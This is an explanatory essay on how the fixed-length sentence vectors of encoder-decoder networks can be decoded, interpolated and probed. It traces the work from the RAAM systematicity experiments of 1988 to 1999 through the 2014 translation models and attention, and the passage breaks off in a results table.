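# Decoding and interpolating sentence encodings: reading the internal vectors of sequence-to-sequence models

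## What a sentence encoding is and how it can be read

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes in one piece of text and writes another, such as the French translation of an English sentence. In its simplest form it has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the input sentence into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the same for every sentence. This vector is the sentence's encoding, and the decoder writes the output from it alone.

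An encoding is typically a vector of a thousand or more numbers, and nobody decides what they stand for. Training only adjusts the network until its output is good. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to work out what such vectors represent, often by giving a vector to the decoder and looking at the text it produces. Much of the difficulty is deciding what that text is evidence for.

### From words to a vector

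A network computes with numbers, so words must first be turned into numbers. The simplest scheme, as Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015) explain in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, is the one-hot code. Each word in a fixed vocabulary gets a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. In a four-word vocabulary, the first word is 1000 and the second is 0100. This wastes space and makes every word equally unlike every other, so "cat" is no closer to "kitten" than to "Tuesday". Most networks therefore replace the one-hot code with a shorter vector of learned numbers, which allows words with similar uses to have similar vectors.

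A recurrent encoder goes through the sentence one word at a time and keeps a running vector, the hidden state. If xₜ is the vector of the t-th word and hₜ the state after it, each step computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

with the same function f at every position. In the plainest version, f multiplies the old state and the new word by two learned tables of weights, adds the results and squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The final state depends on all the words and on their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" can end in different places.

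Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, used the encoder's state after an end-of-sequence symbol, a vector of 1,000 numbers, as a "summary" of the whole input. Their vocabulary of 15,000 words per language covered about 93 per cent of the text. They replaced every other word, such as a rare surname, with the same "unknown" symbol before encoding, so the summary could not record which word it was.

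Plain recurrent networks are hard to train because the influence of an early word tends to shrink or grow exponentially as the sentence goes on. Later encoders mostly use gates, learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state is kept at each step. The best-known gated design is the LSTM (long short-term memory) of 1997. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) described the first large translation model of this kind. The model stacked four LSTM layers and encoded each sentence as a vector of 8,000 numbers, which the paper calls v.

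### Writing text from the vector

The decoder is a second recurrent network, and v is its starting state. At each step it computes one raw score for every word in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities. One word is the output for that step; it goes back in as the next input, and the process runs until the decoder produces an end-of-sentence symbol. The probability of a whole output y = y₁ … y_T is then

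p(y | v) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | v, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Training raises the logarithm of this probability for the correct output, adjusting encoder and decoder together. It uses the correct previous words at each step, whatever the decoder would have written itself, a practice known as teacher forcing. When the correct output is simply the input sentence again, the pair is an autoencoder. (A variational autoencoder does the same with a probability distribution in place of a single vector.)

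Without v, the formula becomes a product of p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), which is a language model, a system that predicts each word from the words before it. Sutskever and colleagues describe their decoder as essentially a language model with the input sentence as an extra condition. A well-trained English decoder can therefore write passable English from a vector that carries very little information. After "the cat sat on the", for example, it hardly needs v to predict "mat". Fluent output is thus evidence about the decoder, and only the words it could not have predicted without v are evidence about the vector.

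In *ReconSpan*, Li (2026) trained the language model Llama-3-8B to work from vectors instead of text and tested it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require finding facts in ten documents. The model answered 17.0 per cent of the questions correctly with the right vectors and 18.0 per cent with vectors from a different example, so there is no reason to credit the vectors with any of the original score. Swapping the vectors takes very little work, and a claim that decoded text reflects its vector should pass this test.

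### Choosing the words and scoring the result

The formula assigns probabilities to sentences, but choosing one requires a decoding method. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next word at each step. It is deterministic but can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose "the" has probability 0.5 as the first word and "a" has 0.4, while the best continuation has probability 0.4 after "the" and 0.9 after "a". Greedy decoding chooses "the" and produces a sentence with probability 0.20, although the best sentence starting with "a" has probability 0.36.

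Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial sentences instead of one. At each step it extends all of them with every word in the vocabulary and keeps only the B most probable results. Any that reach the end symbol go onto a list of finished candidates. With B = 1 this is greedy decoding. The benefit of a larger beam can be modest. The best system of Sutskever and colleagues, an ensemble of five networks, scored 33.00 on the BLEU scale (explained below) with a beam of 1, 34.50 with a beam of 2 and 34.81 with a beam of 12.

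Greedy decoding is also fragile, because a wrong word becomes part of the input for every later word. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, studied single vectors, each optimised until a Llama model reproduced a given passage from it. Under teacher forcing, the 8-billion-parameter model got 99.1 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) right. Under greedy decoding from the same vectors, it got 0.4 per cent right. The few errors under teacher forcing were at the first two positions, and greedy decoding never recovered from a wrong opening. A reconstruction score therefore means little unless the decoding method is known.

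Two scores are common. Exact match is the share of texts that come back word for word. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, gives partial credit for overlap:

BLEU = B · exp( (1/N) Σₙ log pₙ )

Here pₙ is the fraction of n-word runs in the output that also occur in the reference text, and N is usually 4. B is a brevity penalty, which equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the output's length and r is the reference's. Some papers report the result on a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100.

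BLEU can score a sentence with the opposite meaning higher than a paraphrase. Suppose the reference is "the committee said on Tuesday that it would not raise the price of bread", and the decoder writes "now" for "not". The fractions of one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that match the reference are 13/14, 11/13, 9/12 and 7/11, which give a high BLEU score of about 0.78. The paraphrase "according to the committee, bread will not become more expensive" scores zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference. Lipton and colleagues warn that BLEU tracks human judgement over large sets of translations but predicts it poorly for single sentences.

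The two scores can rank systems in opposite orders. Li compared an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct text with SONAR, a widely used text autoencoder from 2023. Both encode a text as 1,024 numbers. The test texts were windows cut from 500 Wikipedia articles.

| Window length (tokens) | Li: exact match | Li: BLEU | SONAR: exact match | SONAR: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.879 | 0.146 | 0.703 |
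| 16 | 0.452 | 0.844 | 0.066 | 0.722 |
| 32 | 0.022 | 0.563 | 0.008 | 0.668 |
| 64 | 0.000 | 0.281 | 0.000 | 0.454 |

At 32 tokens, SONAR has a higher BLEU score but a lower exact-match rate. The fixed-length windows start and stop mid-sentence, which may not suit a system built for whole sentences. Neither system reproduced any 64-token window exactly. Longer texts can be recovered by using more vectors. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) reports a BLEU of 99.71 for documents averaging 6,725 characters, using a decoder trained to rebuild them from a sequence of embeddings.

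### Three ways to read an encoding

The most direct way to read an encoding is to decode it and compare the output, called the reconstruction, with the original sentence. Details that match the original came either from the vector or from the decoder's learned bias toward likely text. Missing or changed details hint at what the encoder dropped.

The decoder can also be applied to vectors that did not come from encoding a sentence. Interpolation takes the encodings v_A and v_B of two sentences and decodes points on the line between them, (1 − α)v_A + αv_B, as α runs from 0 to 1. Gradual changes in the topic or grammar of the resulting sentences may suggest that neighbouring vectors have related meanings, but a good language model would write well-formed sentences anyway.

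A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a sentence, such as the tense of its main verb, from the sentence's encoding, without using the decoder. A researcher trains the probe on many labelled encodings and tests it on new sentences. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, cautions that an accuracy such as 87.8 per cent can't be judged high or low by itself, because classifiers extract a good deal of information even from the vectors of networks with random weights.

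### Present, easily read, used

People cite results from all of these methods for three claims of quite different strength. The first is that some piece of information is present in the encoding, meaning that some procedure, however elaborate, can recover it. The second is that the information is easily read, meaning that something as simple as a weighted sum of the vector's numbers can recover it. The third is that the network uses the information, meaning that changing it in the vector changes the output to match. Information that is easily read or used must be present, but otherwise none of these properties guarantees another.

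Li's experiments include a case where the vectors contain information that is hard to read from them. On LAMBADA, a task that asks for the last word of a passage, Llama-3-8B got 72.5 per cent right when the autoencoder first turned the vectors back into text, close to its 75.8 per cent on the original text. When it read the vectors directly, it got 10.0 per cent after general training on such input and 20.1 per cent after training on the task itself, so how easily information can be read depends on the reader. In identifying the topic of a news story, the model did about as well from the vectors (74.3 per cent) as from the rebuilt text (73.0 per cent). The comparison between the two methods is imperfect because the vectors read directly also covered the preceding context, while those used to rebuild the text did not.

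Information can also be easy to read from a vector even when the network doesn't use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, yet replacing those vectors no longer affected the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, though probes found little there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers one explanation, that a vector may carry "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. The usual test, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends, is to remove or change the information and see whether the later computation changes as expected.

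Decoding gives narrow evidence about what information the decoder uses. If a reconstruction contains a surname the decoder could not have guessed, the decoder used what v held about that surname. But a decoder may write "walked" because v stores that word, even if v does not represent the past tense in general.

### How much a vector can hold

Picking one word out of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. A twenty-word sentence therefore takes at most about 266 bits, and real English takes fewer because it is partly predictable. A vector of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits, about 120 times as much. A trained network is unlikely to control every binary digit of every number, but even if only the sign of each number is reliable, the vector still holds 1,000 bits, nearly four times what the sentence requires.

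So an encoder has ample room to store a sentence as a bare list of words, which a decoder could copy out perfectly. Exact recovery shows that the vector contains the words and everything that follows from them, including tense, topic and tone, but not whether the encoder arranges any of this information by meaning.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculate that a vector of d numbers with b bits each can determine at most d × b / log₂|V| tokens from a vocabulary of size |V|. For 2,048 numbers of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 128,256, the limit is 32,768 bits, or roughly 1,931 tokens. To measure how much is attainable in practice, they kept a language model's weights fixed and optimised one input vector per text. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of a book at 99 per cent accuracy under teacher forcing. The smaller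 Llama-3.2-1B, whose input vectors have 2,048 numbers, predicted about 426 more tokens correctly with the vector than without it, or some 22 per cent of the limit.

Llama-3.1-8B still recovered up to 792 tokens from one vector when the text was words drawn at random from a dictionary. This test is more telling because a random string has no overall meaning to capture and gives the language model almost nothing to predict from.

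Vectors of this sort convey content poorly. When Tarasov and colleagues placed one at the front of a prompt, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell, even though the prompt still included the original text. Performance collapsed almost entirely when the model had to write out its answers. They think the vector makes the model produce a particular string without encoding anything the model can use flexibly.

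This is limited evidence about encoders, because each vector came from a separate search for one text. An encoder is a single function that has to handle every sentence, including new ones, and that could push it towards giving similar sentences similar encodings. Training only for reconstruction gave Li's encoder some order by meaning, but not much. On STS17, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, closeness between its vectors correlated with the human ratings at only 0.20. SONAR, whose training explicitly draws similar sentences together, reached 0.64, although it was much worse than Li's encoder at reproducing eight tokens exactly. On STSBenchmark, another such set, the correlations were 0.43 for Li's encoder and 0.67 for SONAR.

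## 1988 to 1999: Storing sentences in small networks and getting them back

Some of the first networks that stored whole sentences as vectors and recovered them came out of a dispute about the mind. In the 1980s, connectionists, who model thought with neural networks, were challenging an older theory that the mind works like a computer program, rearranging symbols according to rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) defended the older theory in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued that a thought has parts, and that its content depends on what the parts are and how they fit together. Part of their evidence was that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which they called systematicity. We would expect this if both thoughts consist of the same three pieces in different places, but we have no reason to expect it from a network that doesn't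 store or rearrange structured expressions.

They allowed that a network might handle structure by implementing a symbol system, much as different computers can run the same program. But then the network would add nothing to the theory of thought. Connectionists therefore had to do more than put a sentence into a vector and get it back. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) describes the challenge as explaining systematicity without merely implementing a symbol system.

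### Folding a tree into a vector

Pollack's *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* described a network for storage called recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM. It is an autoencoder whose encoder compresses two vectors into one of the same length as each, and whose decoder turns that vector back into two. Because the encoder's output can also serve as one of its inputs, it can be applied repeatedly to encode a tree of any depth as a single vector.

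Pollack's first experiment used five symbols for parts of speech: D (determiner), A (adjective), N (noun), V (verb) and P (preposition). Each symbol had a one-hot code of five numbers, padded with five zeros. The network had 20 inputs, 10 units in the middle and 20 outputs. If [a, b] stands for two vectors placed side by side, the two halves of the network compute

r = σ(W[a, b] + c) and [a′, b′] = σ(Ur + d)

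where W and U are tables of learned weights, c and d are learned offsets, and σ squashes every number into the range from 0 to 1.

The tree ((D N) V) has the shape of "the dog barked". Encoding starts with the innermost bracket. The encoder combines the codes for D and N into ten numbers, r₁, that represent "the dog". It then combines r₁ with the code for V to produce r₂, the encoding of the whole tree. To decode r₂, the network applies U and gets two vectors, one close to r₁ and the other close to the code for V. A separate test checks whether each vector is close enough to a symbol's code. The vector for V passes, so that branch is finished. The approximate copy of r₁ fails, so the network applies U to it and gets D and N.

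Training teaches the network only single steps, such as recovering D and N from r₁. Pollack argued by induction that if the copy of r₁ is close enough to the original, the network will also recover its parts correctly. The vector r₁ is also a training target that changes whenever the weights do.

Unlike a translation model's decoder, this decoder never receives the words it has already produced, but its weights can still bias it towards the kinds of sentence it was trained on.

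### What Pollack's encodings held

Pollack trained the network on seven trees, or fifteen counting the smaller trees inside them. He then sorted the encodings by phrase type and found that phrases of the same type had similar encodings, even though the network had been given no information about phrase types. The third of the ten numbers in each encoding seemed to separate sentences from everything else, and the fifth seemed to distinguish adjective phrases.

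A simpler explanation, though, is that the encodings reflect the left-hand part of each tree, which in these fifteen trees almost always matches the phrase type. Every adjective phrase starts with A, every prepositional phrase with P and every verb phrase with V, while every sentence has a noun phrase on the left. The decoder has to recover the left-hand part from the encoding, so trees with similar left-hand parts are likely to have similar encodings whether or not the network has learned any grammar. The one exception to the pattern supports this explanation. The tree ((D N) (P (D N))), as in "the dog in the garden", is a noun phrase but has another noun phrase on its left, and Pollack remarks that its encoding belongs with the sentences. He explained this by noting that the tree never occurred inside a larger one, so nothing required the network to encode it differently.

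After training on seven examples, the network could also represent 32 trees it had not seen. Pollack noted that this was far from the unlimited supply of sentences that linguists have in mind.

Pollack addressed the other half of the challenge with a larger network, which combined three vectors at a time into a single vector of 16 numbers. It stored trees such as (THOUGHT PAT (KNEW JOHN (LOVED MARY JOHN))), and it could represent all 16 versions of "X loved Y" with X and Y drawn from John, Mary, Pat and "man". He then trained a separate network to turn the encoding of "X loved Y" into the encoding of "Y loved X", using 12 of the 16 pairs, and it got the other 4 right. This network worked directly on the whole encoding, and people came to call such operations "holistic". A conventional program would have to unpack the sentence, swap X and Y, and pack everything up again.

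### Turning active sentences into passive ones

Four test cases are very few, but David Chalmers published a larger experiment in 1990, which Hammerton (1998) describes in detail in *Exploiting Holistic Computation*. Five names and five verbs gave 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Helen", and 125 passive ones, such as "Helen is loved by John". A RAAM stored each sentence as 13 numbers. After training on 80 sentences, it correctly recovered 67 of 80 new ones, or about 84 per cent.

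A second network learned to turn the encoding of an active sentence into the encoding of its passive. Niklasson and Linaker (2000), in *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, report that when the RAAM had trained on all the sentences and the second network on only some of the pairs, the second network got every remaining pair right. According to Hammerton, the errors that did occur in Chalmers's experiment came from storing and recovering the sentences, not from converting them to the passive. In a philosophical paper, Chalmers also argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was structurally flawed and overlooked the role of distributed representations, in which many units together represent each thing.

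### Word sequences and what can be done with them

Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1992), in *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum*, written in 1991, encoded sentences as sequences of words instead of trees. They used a sequential RAAM, which takes in one word at a time together with the encoding of the words before it. Its encoder is therefore recurrent, like those in the translation models of 2014. The decoder works in reverse, returning the last word first along with an encoding of the remaining words.

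They began with a small network that stored each of the eight three-letter strings of A and B as two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and recovered six of the strings correctly. The network decoded the last letter as B whenever h₂ was less than 1.78h₁ − 0.801, so reading that letter required both numbers. It decoded the middle letter as B whenever h₂ was above 0.30.

The main experiment used 26 words and a grammar that allowed 341 sentences of two or three words, such as "jane flee junglebeast". Each encoding had 30 numbers. After about 21,000 passes through 100 training sentences, the network recovered all of them and 80 of 100 new ones. In 15 of the 20 failures, the decoder activated the right words, but at least one too weakly to count. The other five outputs contained a wrong word, usually of the same grammatical class as the right one, as when "jane" replaced "jeep".

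Blank and colleagues also tried 20 ungrammatical sentences, and the network recovered only 7. Six of those seven broke the rules subtly, like "tarzan chase bigfoot" (the grammar lets only fierce creatures chase). Most of the test sentences were blatantly ungrammatical, like "eat tree eat", and the network recovered just one of them. It had evidently adapted to the sentences it was likely to receive. Picking one of the 341 legal sentences takes about 8.4 bits, compared with about 14.2 for one of the 18,252 possible strings of two or three words. We can't tell from this test whether the encoder dropped the odd words or the decoder replaced them with likelier ones, since both were trained on the same sentences.

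They then trained further networks directly on the encodings. Some were detectors, which classified whether a sentence had a particular property and were forerunners of the classifiers now called probes. The table gives the detectors' accuracy on encodings not used to train them, with separate figures for sentences the RAAM had learned and sentences new to it.

| Task | Encodings used in training | Correct, RAAM had learned the sentence | Correct, sentence new to the RAAM |
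|---|---|---|---|
| Does it mention a fierce creature? | 50 | 88% of 50 | 85% of 100 |
| Does it mention a fierce creature and a human? | 50 | 84% of 50 | 85% of 100 |
| Produce all the words at once | 50 | 81% of 150 word slots | not tested |
| Turn "X chase Y" into "Y flee X" | 16 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The detector scores are hard to judge without knowing how well a network would score by always answering yes. The four fierce creatures occur 84 times in the 100 training sentences, so that score might be high. More informatively, the detectors had trouble with only two of 15 sentences that the RAAM failed to decode. The encodings evidently still held some information that another network could read, even when the decoder could not recover the sentence.

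One detector failed at its task, which was to detect whether the subject and object of a sentence were the same, as in "bigfoot see bigfoot". It handled familiar pairs and new verbs, but it answered no to every sentence of the form "tarzan … tarzan" or "jane … jane", because neither name had occurred twice in a training sentence. Blank and colleagues suspected that the encoding of a word in first position had no simple relation to its encoding in third position.

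### Balogh: what was inside Chalmers's encodings

Chalmers had assumed that his encodings were distributed, with no separate piece for each word. Imre Balogh tested this assumption in a 1994 thesis. According to Hammerton, Balogh set one number of an encoding to zero, decoded the result and looked at which words came out wrong. Zeroing a number should slightly damage every word if every number contributes to every word, but damage only one word if the words are stored in separate places.

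Balogh found that a different group of numbers determined the word in each position, with slight overlap between groups, and that a further number marked the sentence as active or passive. He could edit a sentence by changing the right group, much as a program changes an entry in a list. This is strong evidence about how the decoder used these encodings, because Balogh changed the vector and saw the output change. His finding also makes Chalmers's result less surprising. With encodings like these, turning an active sentence into a passive one requires little more than moving the contents of some groups and changing the marker, which a small network could well learn from a few dozen examples.

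Balogh concluded that Chalmers had not shown holistic computation, and that other RAAMs would probably turn out the same. Hammerton disagreed on both points. He defined holistic computation as acting on all the parts of an object at once, without searching for them. Chalmers's second network does this regardless of how the encodings are laid out. But Hammerton accepted that his definition also covers a parallel computer that shuffles a list, so the experiment no longer shows a difference in principle between networks and symbol systems. On other RAAMs, he cited Lonnie Chrisman, who looked for single numbers with a fixed meaning in a sequential RAAM and found only scattered cases. Neither objection refutes Balogh's finding about Chalmers's own encodings.

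### Hadley: words in new positions

Robert Hadley objected to how researchers had tested for systematicity. He criticised two other networks in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (1992), and in 1994 he extended the criticism to six, including those of Pollack and Chalmers. *Strong Systematicity within Connectionism* (Phillips, 1994) summarises his argument. A person who has met the name John only as the subject of sentences can still understand "Mary loves John". Hadley called this ability strong systematicity, and he found no clear demonstration of it in any of the six networks. In some cases the training sentences had almost certainly shown every word in every position, and in others the word codes already contained the grammatical categories the network was supposed to learn.

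Both complaints apply to the RAAM experiments. Leaving out four of Pollack's sixteen pairs removes a name from a position only if all four pairs have that name in that position, which happens in 8 of the 1,820 possible choices. Each of Chalmers's word codes had two 1s, one of which marked the word as a noun or a verb. Niklasson and Linaker later got perfect results on new sentences in Chalmers's original set-up by choosing different word codes. They concluded that the RAAM itself had not caused the earlier errors. But their codes also gave nouns and verbs different characteristics, so their results don't answer Hadley.

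Phillips traced the problem to the weights. In networks of this kind, the weights that handle a word in one position are independent of those that handle it in another, so nothing the network learns about John as a subject carries over to John as an object. He built a different network that passes every noun through the same weights and stores it by multiplying its vector with a vector for its position. He trained it on 20 short sentences, each followed by a question. It correctly answered 92 per cent of the test questions about nouns in new positions, even when no noun had occurred as both subject and object in training. So networks can do what Hadley asked, at least on a toy task. But Phillips likened the features responsible to the variables and types of conventional programs, which revives Fodor and Pylyshyn's suspicion that a successful network would really be a symbol system.

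### Hammerton: trying it again with sequences

Hammerton set out to repeat Chalmers's experiment with a sequential RAAM, which other researchers had reported to be easier to train. He trained it on 130 of the 250 sentences and tested it on the other 120. He compared standard training with a more elaborate method developed by Stan Kwasny and Barry Kalman, and he compared Chalmers's word codes with one-hot codes. The table shows the percentage of sentences the network decoded without error.

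| Training method | Numbers in the encoding | Chalmers's word codes: trained / new | One-hot codes: trained / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 | 0.8 / 1.7 | 3.1 / 0.0 |
| Standard | 39 | 42.3 / 21.7 | 32.3 / 17.5 |
| Kwasny and Kalman | 12 | 46.9 / 45.0 | 31.5 / 20.8 |
| Kwasny and Kalman | 39 | 85.3 / 87.5 | 50.0 / 50.0 |

No version learned even its training sentences perfectly, although the longer encodings were three times the size of Chalmers's. Hammerton repeated the 39-number run with standard training, using word codes that had two 1s in random places, and the scores fell to 20.0 per cent on trained sentences and 12.5 per cent on new ones. The marker for nouns and verbs in the earlier codes had accounted for part of the higher scores, as Hadley's complaint would suggest.

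The failure is partly due to the lack of a tree, which would have made the network's task much easier. Chalmers's RAAM received sentences already divided into phrases, so it needed only about two encodings per sentence, one for each step of the packing. The sequential version needs four on average, and the first word of a five-word passive must still be recoverable after five rounds of compression. Blank and colleagues had an easier task because their sentences were no longer than three words. Hammerton could not explain why Kwasny and Kalman had done so much better on sequences averaging 31 symbols.

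Lack of room was not the reason, at least for the longer encodings. Hammerton worked out by hand a set of weights that stores every sentence perfectly in an encoding of 20 numbers. The encoding is divided into five banks, and each new word goes into the first bank while the earlier words move along by one. Training did not find this solution, which stores a bare list of words and reflects no grammar or meaning.

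Hammerton also tested whether a second network could turn active sentences into passive ones using these encodings. Many sentences came back with errors anyway, so he counted only the extra wrong words that the change of voice introduced. The 39-number encodings trained by Kwasny and Kalman's method on one-hot codes gave 0.13 extra errors per new sentence, and none after longer training, so holistic operations could work on sequences too. But the encodings that had been best for recovering sentences, with 87.5 per cent of new ones correct, did worst. They gave 1.31 extra errors per new sentence, and 0.75 after longer training. Hammerton found this puzzling, and guessed that in learning to store more sentences, the network had arrived at encodings that small disturbances could easily upset.

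## 2013 to 2015: Translation networks and the idea of a thought vector

The translation networks of 2013 and 2014 encoded real sentences from news reports and parliamentary debates and decoded them into another language, whereas the RAAM experiments had reconstructed toy sentences. Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco had proposed a similar design for translation in 1997, called "recursive hetero-associative memories", a name that echoes Pollack's. Sutskever and colleagues credit Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom (2013) with first mapping a sentence to a vector and back, which is fair if we leave out toy sentences. Kalchbrenner and Blunsom used their network only to re-rank candidate translations from a phrase-based system, an older kind that looks up short phrases in a large table of translated pairs and joins the results.

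### An English sentence in 8,000 numbers

Sutskever and colleagues translated without a phrase table. They trained their network on 12 million sentence pairs, with 304 million English words and 348 million French words. Each of its four LSTM layers has 1,000 cells, and each cell passes on two numbers (its stored content and its output), for a total of 8,000 numbers per sentence. Training took about ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors.

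Sutskever and colleagues also fed in the English words backwards. Suppose the sentence a b c has the translation α β γ. In the normal order, every word is three steps from its translation. With the order c b a α β γ, the distances are one step for a, three for b and five for c. The average is still three, but the network has some short connections to learn from at the start of training. Reversing the words raised the BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6, though they say they can't fully explain the gain.

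Their best score, 34.81, beat the 33.30 of a phrase-based system on the same test. It came from five networks that chose each word together, each with its own encoding, so the translation drew on 40,000 numbers, though people usually credit the score to a single vector. One network with one vector scored 30.59, which is below the phrase-based system but still remarkable for a method with no dictionary or grammar.

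### Does translation group sentences by meaning?

Sutskever and colleagues argued that a vector that supports good translation should capture what the sentence means, because a translation is roughly a paraphrase of its source. Sentences with similar meanings should therefore have nearby vectors. Autoencoder training encourages this less, because the network has to reproduce the exact words.

The argument is plausible but not conclusive. Training scores the French words one at a time and never compares two English sentences. If "the film starts at eight" and "the movie begins at eight" have the same French translation, the decoder must produce the same output from both vectors. Placing the vectors close together may be the easiest way to achieve that, but the decoder can also learn to produce the same output from distant vectors.

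By the same argument, though, the vector should distinguish active sentences from passive ones. French has a passive too, and translators often keep it, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary is loved by John" will usually have different French targets. The decoder needs information about voice to choose between them.

### What a flat picture can show

The evidence from Sutskever and colleagues was a two-dimensional plot of the network's hidden states for a few phrases they had chosen. The phrases fell into groups by meaning, and the researchers concluded that the vectors are sensitive to word order and "fairly insensitive" to replacing the active voice with the passive.

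They made the plot with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of flattening long vectors. PCA first subtracts the average vector from each vector, which leaves differences d₁, …, dₙ. It then finds the direction u₁, a vector of length 1, for which the sum

Σᵢ (dᵢ · u₁)²

is largest. This is the direction in which the points are most spread out. The second direction, u₂, has the largest spread of all those at right angles to u₁. Each phrase appears in the picture at the position (dᵢ · u₁, dᵢ · u₂), and everything the vectors do in other directions disappears.

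Discarding directions can shrink the distance between two points but never increase it. Two phrases that are far apart in the picture must therefore have different vectors, but two that look close may be far apart in a direction the picture leaves out. So the picture supports the claim about word order, which depends on phrases being far apart, much better than the claim about voice, which depends on phrases being close together.

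Sentences that sit close together in a PCA plot can be far apart in the original space, as an invented example shows. Suppose eight sentences differ in three ways, each along its own direction. Swapping who does what to whom moves the vector by 6 units, changing the verb moves it by 4, and changing the voice moves it by 3.8. A two-dimensional PCA plot keeps only the first two directions, so every active sentence lands on the same point as its passive. The plot preserves 78 per cent of the total spread but makes voice appear to have no effect on the vector, even though changing the voice moves it almost as far as changing the verb.

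Sutskever and colleagues did not report how much of the variance their two-dimensional plot preserved. That figure would also need a baseline, because two dimensions always capture a sizeable share of the variance among a few points. For six long vectors of random numbers, the best two dimensions capture about 40 per cent. A better test would measure the distances between the full vectors for hundreds of active and passive sentence pairs, and compare them with the distances for pairs that differ in some other way.

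Short distances between encodings would still not mean that the information was lost. Balogh found a single number that marked voice in Chalmers's encodings. One such number among 8,000 would barely change an encoding's position, but a decoder could easily read it.

The finding about word order is safer but more modest, because almost any recurrent encoder, even one with random weights, gives "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" different vectors. The grouping may also have a mundane explanation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) point out in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* that recurrent networks tend to represent recent inputs best. If the network in the picture read its input backwards, the last word it read was the first word of the phrase, so phrases could separate by first word even if the vectors didn't record who did what. An active sentence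 and its passive begin with different words, so grouping them together would count against this explanation, but only if they are also close in the full space.

### Maps of phrases

Earlier in 2014, Cho and colleagues had drawn similar maps for the encoder with 1,000 numbers. They had trained it on pairs from a phrase table. A phrase-based system used its probabilities as an extra score for each pair, which raised BLEU from 33.30 to 33.87.

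Their map covered 5,000 randomly chosen phrases of four or more words, a better sample than a few phrases picked by hand. They used a version of t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together but doesn't preserve larger distances. They found one cluster of phrases about lengths of time, another of countries and regions, and others with similar grammar when they zoomed in on parts of the map. They concluded that the encodings capture both meaning and syntax.

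*Deep learning*, a review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) in *Nature*, includes a close-up of such a map to illustrate that phrases with similar meanings lie close together. Of the seventeen phrases shown, fourteen are about time, such as "the past few days" and "in the coming months". The other three are versions of "the two groups" and "dispute between the two", which have nothing to do with time but share the word "two" with "the last two decades". Fifteen of the seventeen contain either "few" or "two". Shared words, which can be found without a neural network, could explain much of this cluster.

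### Long sentences and the end of the single vector

Single-vector translation worked poorly on long sentences. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, September 2014) tested a network that encoded each sentence as 1,000 numbers and was trained on sentences of up to 30 words. The network scored 13.92 on the whole test set, against 33.30 for the phrase-based system. On sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words, the gap was much smaller, at 27.03 against 35.40.

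One of their long examples is about balancing "adequate access" to licensed marijuana against a ban on cannabis businesses near schools and playgrounds. The network produced grammatical French about balancing the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection company. The vector seems to have kept the ideas of a question, a balance, children and a business, and the decoder made a sentence out of them. We would expect this from a competent language model given a vector containing only part of the message.

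Cho and colleagues thought the most obvious explanation was that a fixed vector lacks the capacity for a long sentence, so the network may "sacrifice" some topics to remember others. They also had reason to suspect the decoder, because a very different encoder, which merges neighbouring words step by step into a tree, had the same problem when used with the same type of decoder.

A thousand numbers can hold a lot, so the encoding probably didn't run out of room. The results of Sutskever and colleagues also suggest that learning was the harder part. Their network lost no quality on sentences of under 35 words and only a little on the longest. Its encoding was eight times as long as that of Cho's network, so the comparison isn't clean. But reversing the order of the input words made their own networks much better at long sentences without adding any room to the encoding.

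Bahdanau and colleagues conjectured that the fixed vector was a bottleneck, and got rid of it. Their encoder runs over the sentence in both directions and keeps a vector hⱼ for every word j, with 1,000 numbers from the forward pass and 1,000 from the backward pass. Before the decoder writes its i-th word, a small network a compares the decoder's current state sᵢ₋₁ with each of these vectors and gives it a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the decoder receives the weighted sum:

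eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ), αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ), cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

With attention, each output word gets its own vector cᵢ, drawn mostly from the relevant part of the source. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the attention weights for "zone" were on "Area", and for the next two words they moved back through the source one word at a time.

The table gives BLEU scores with and without attention. The network without it is the one from Cho and colleagues.

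| System | All test sentences | Sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Single vector, trained on up to 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
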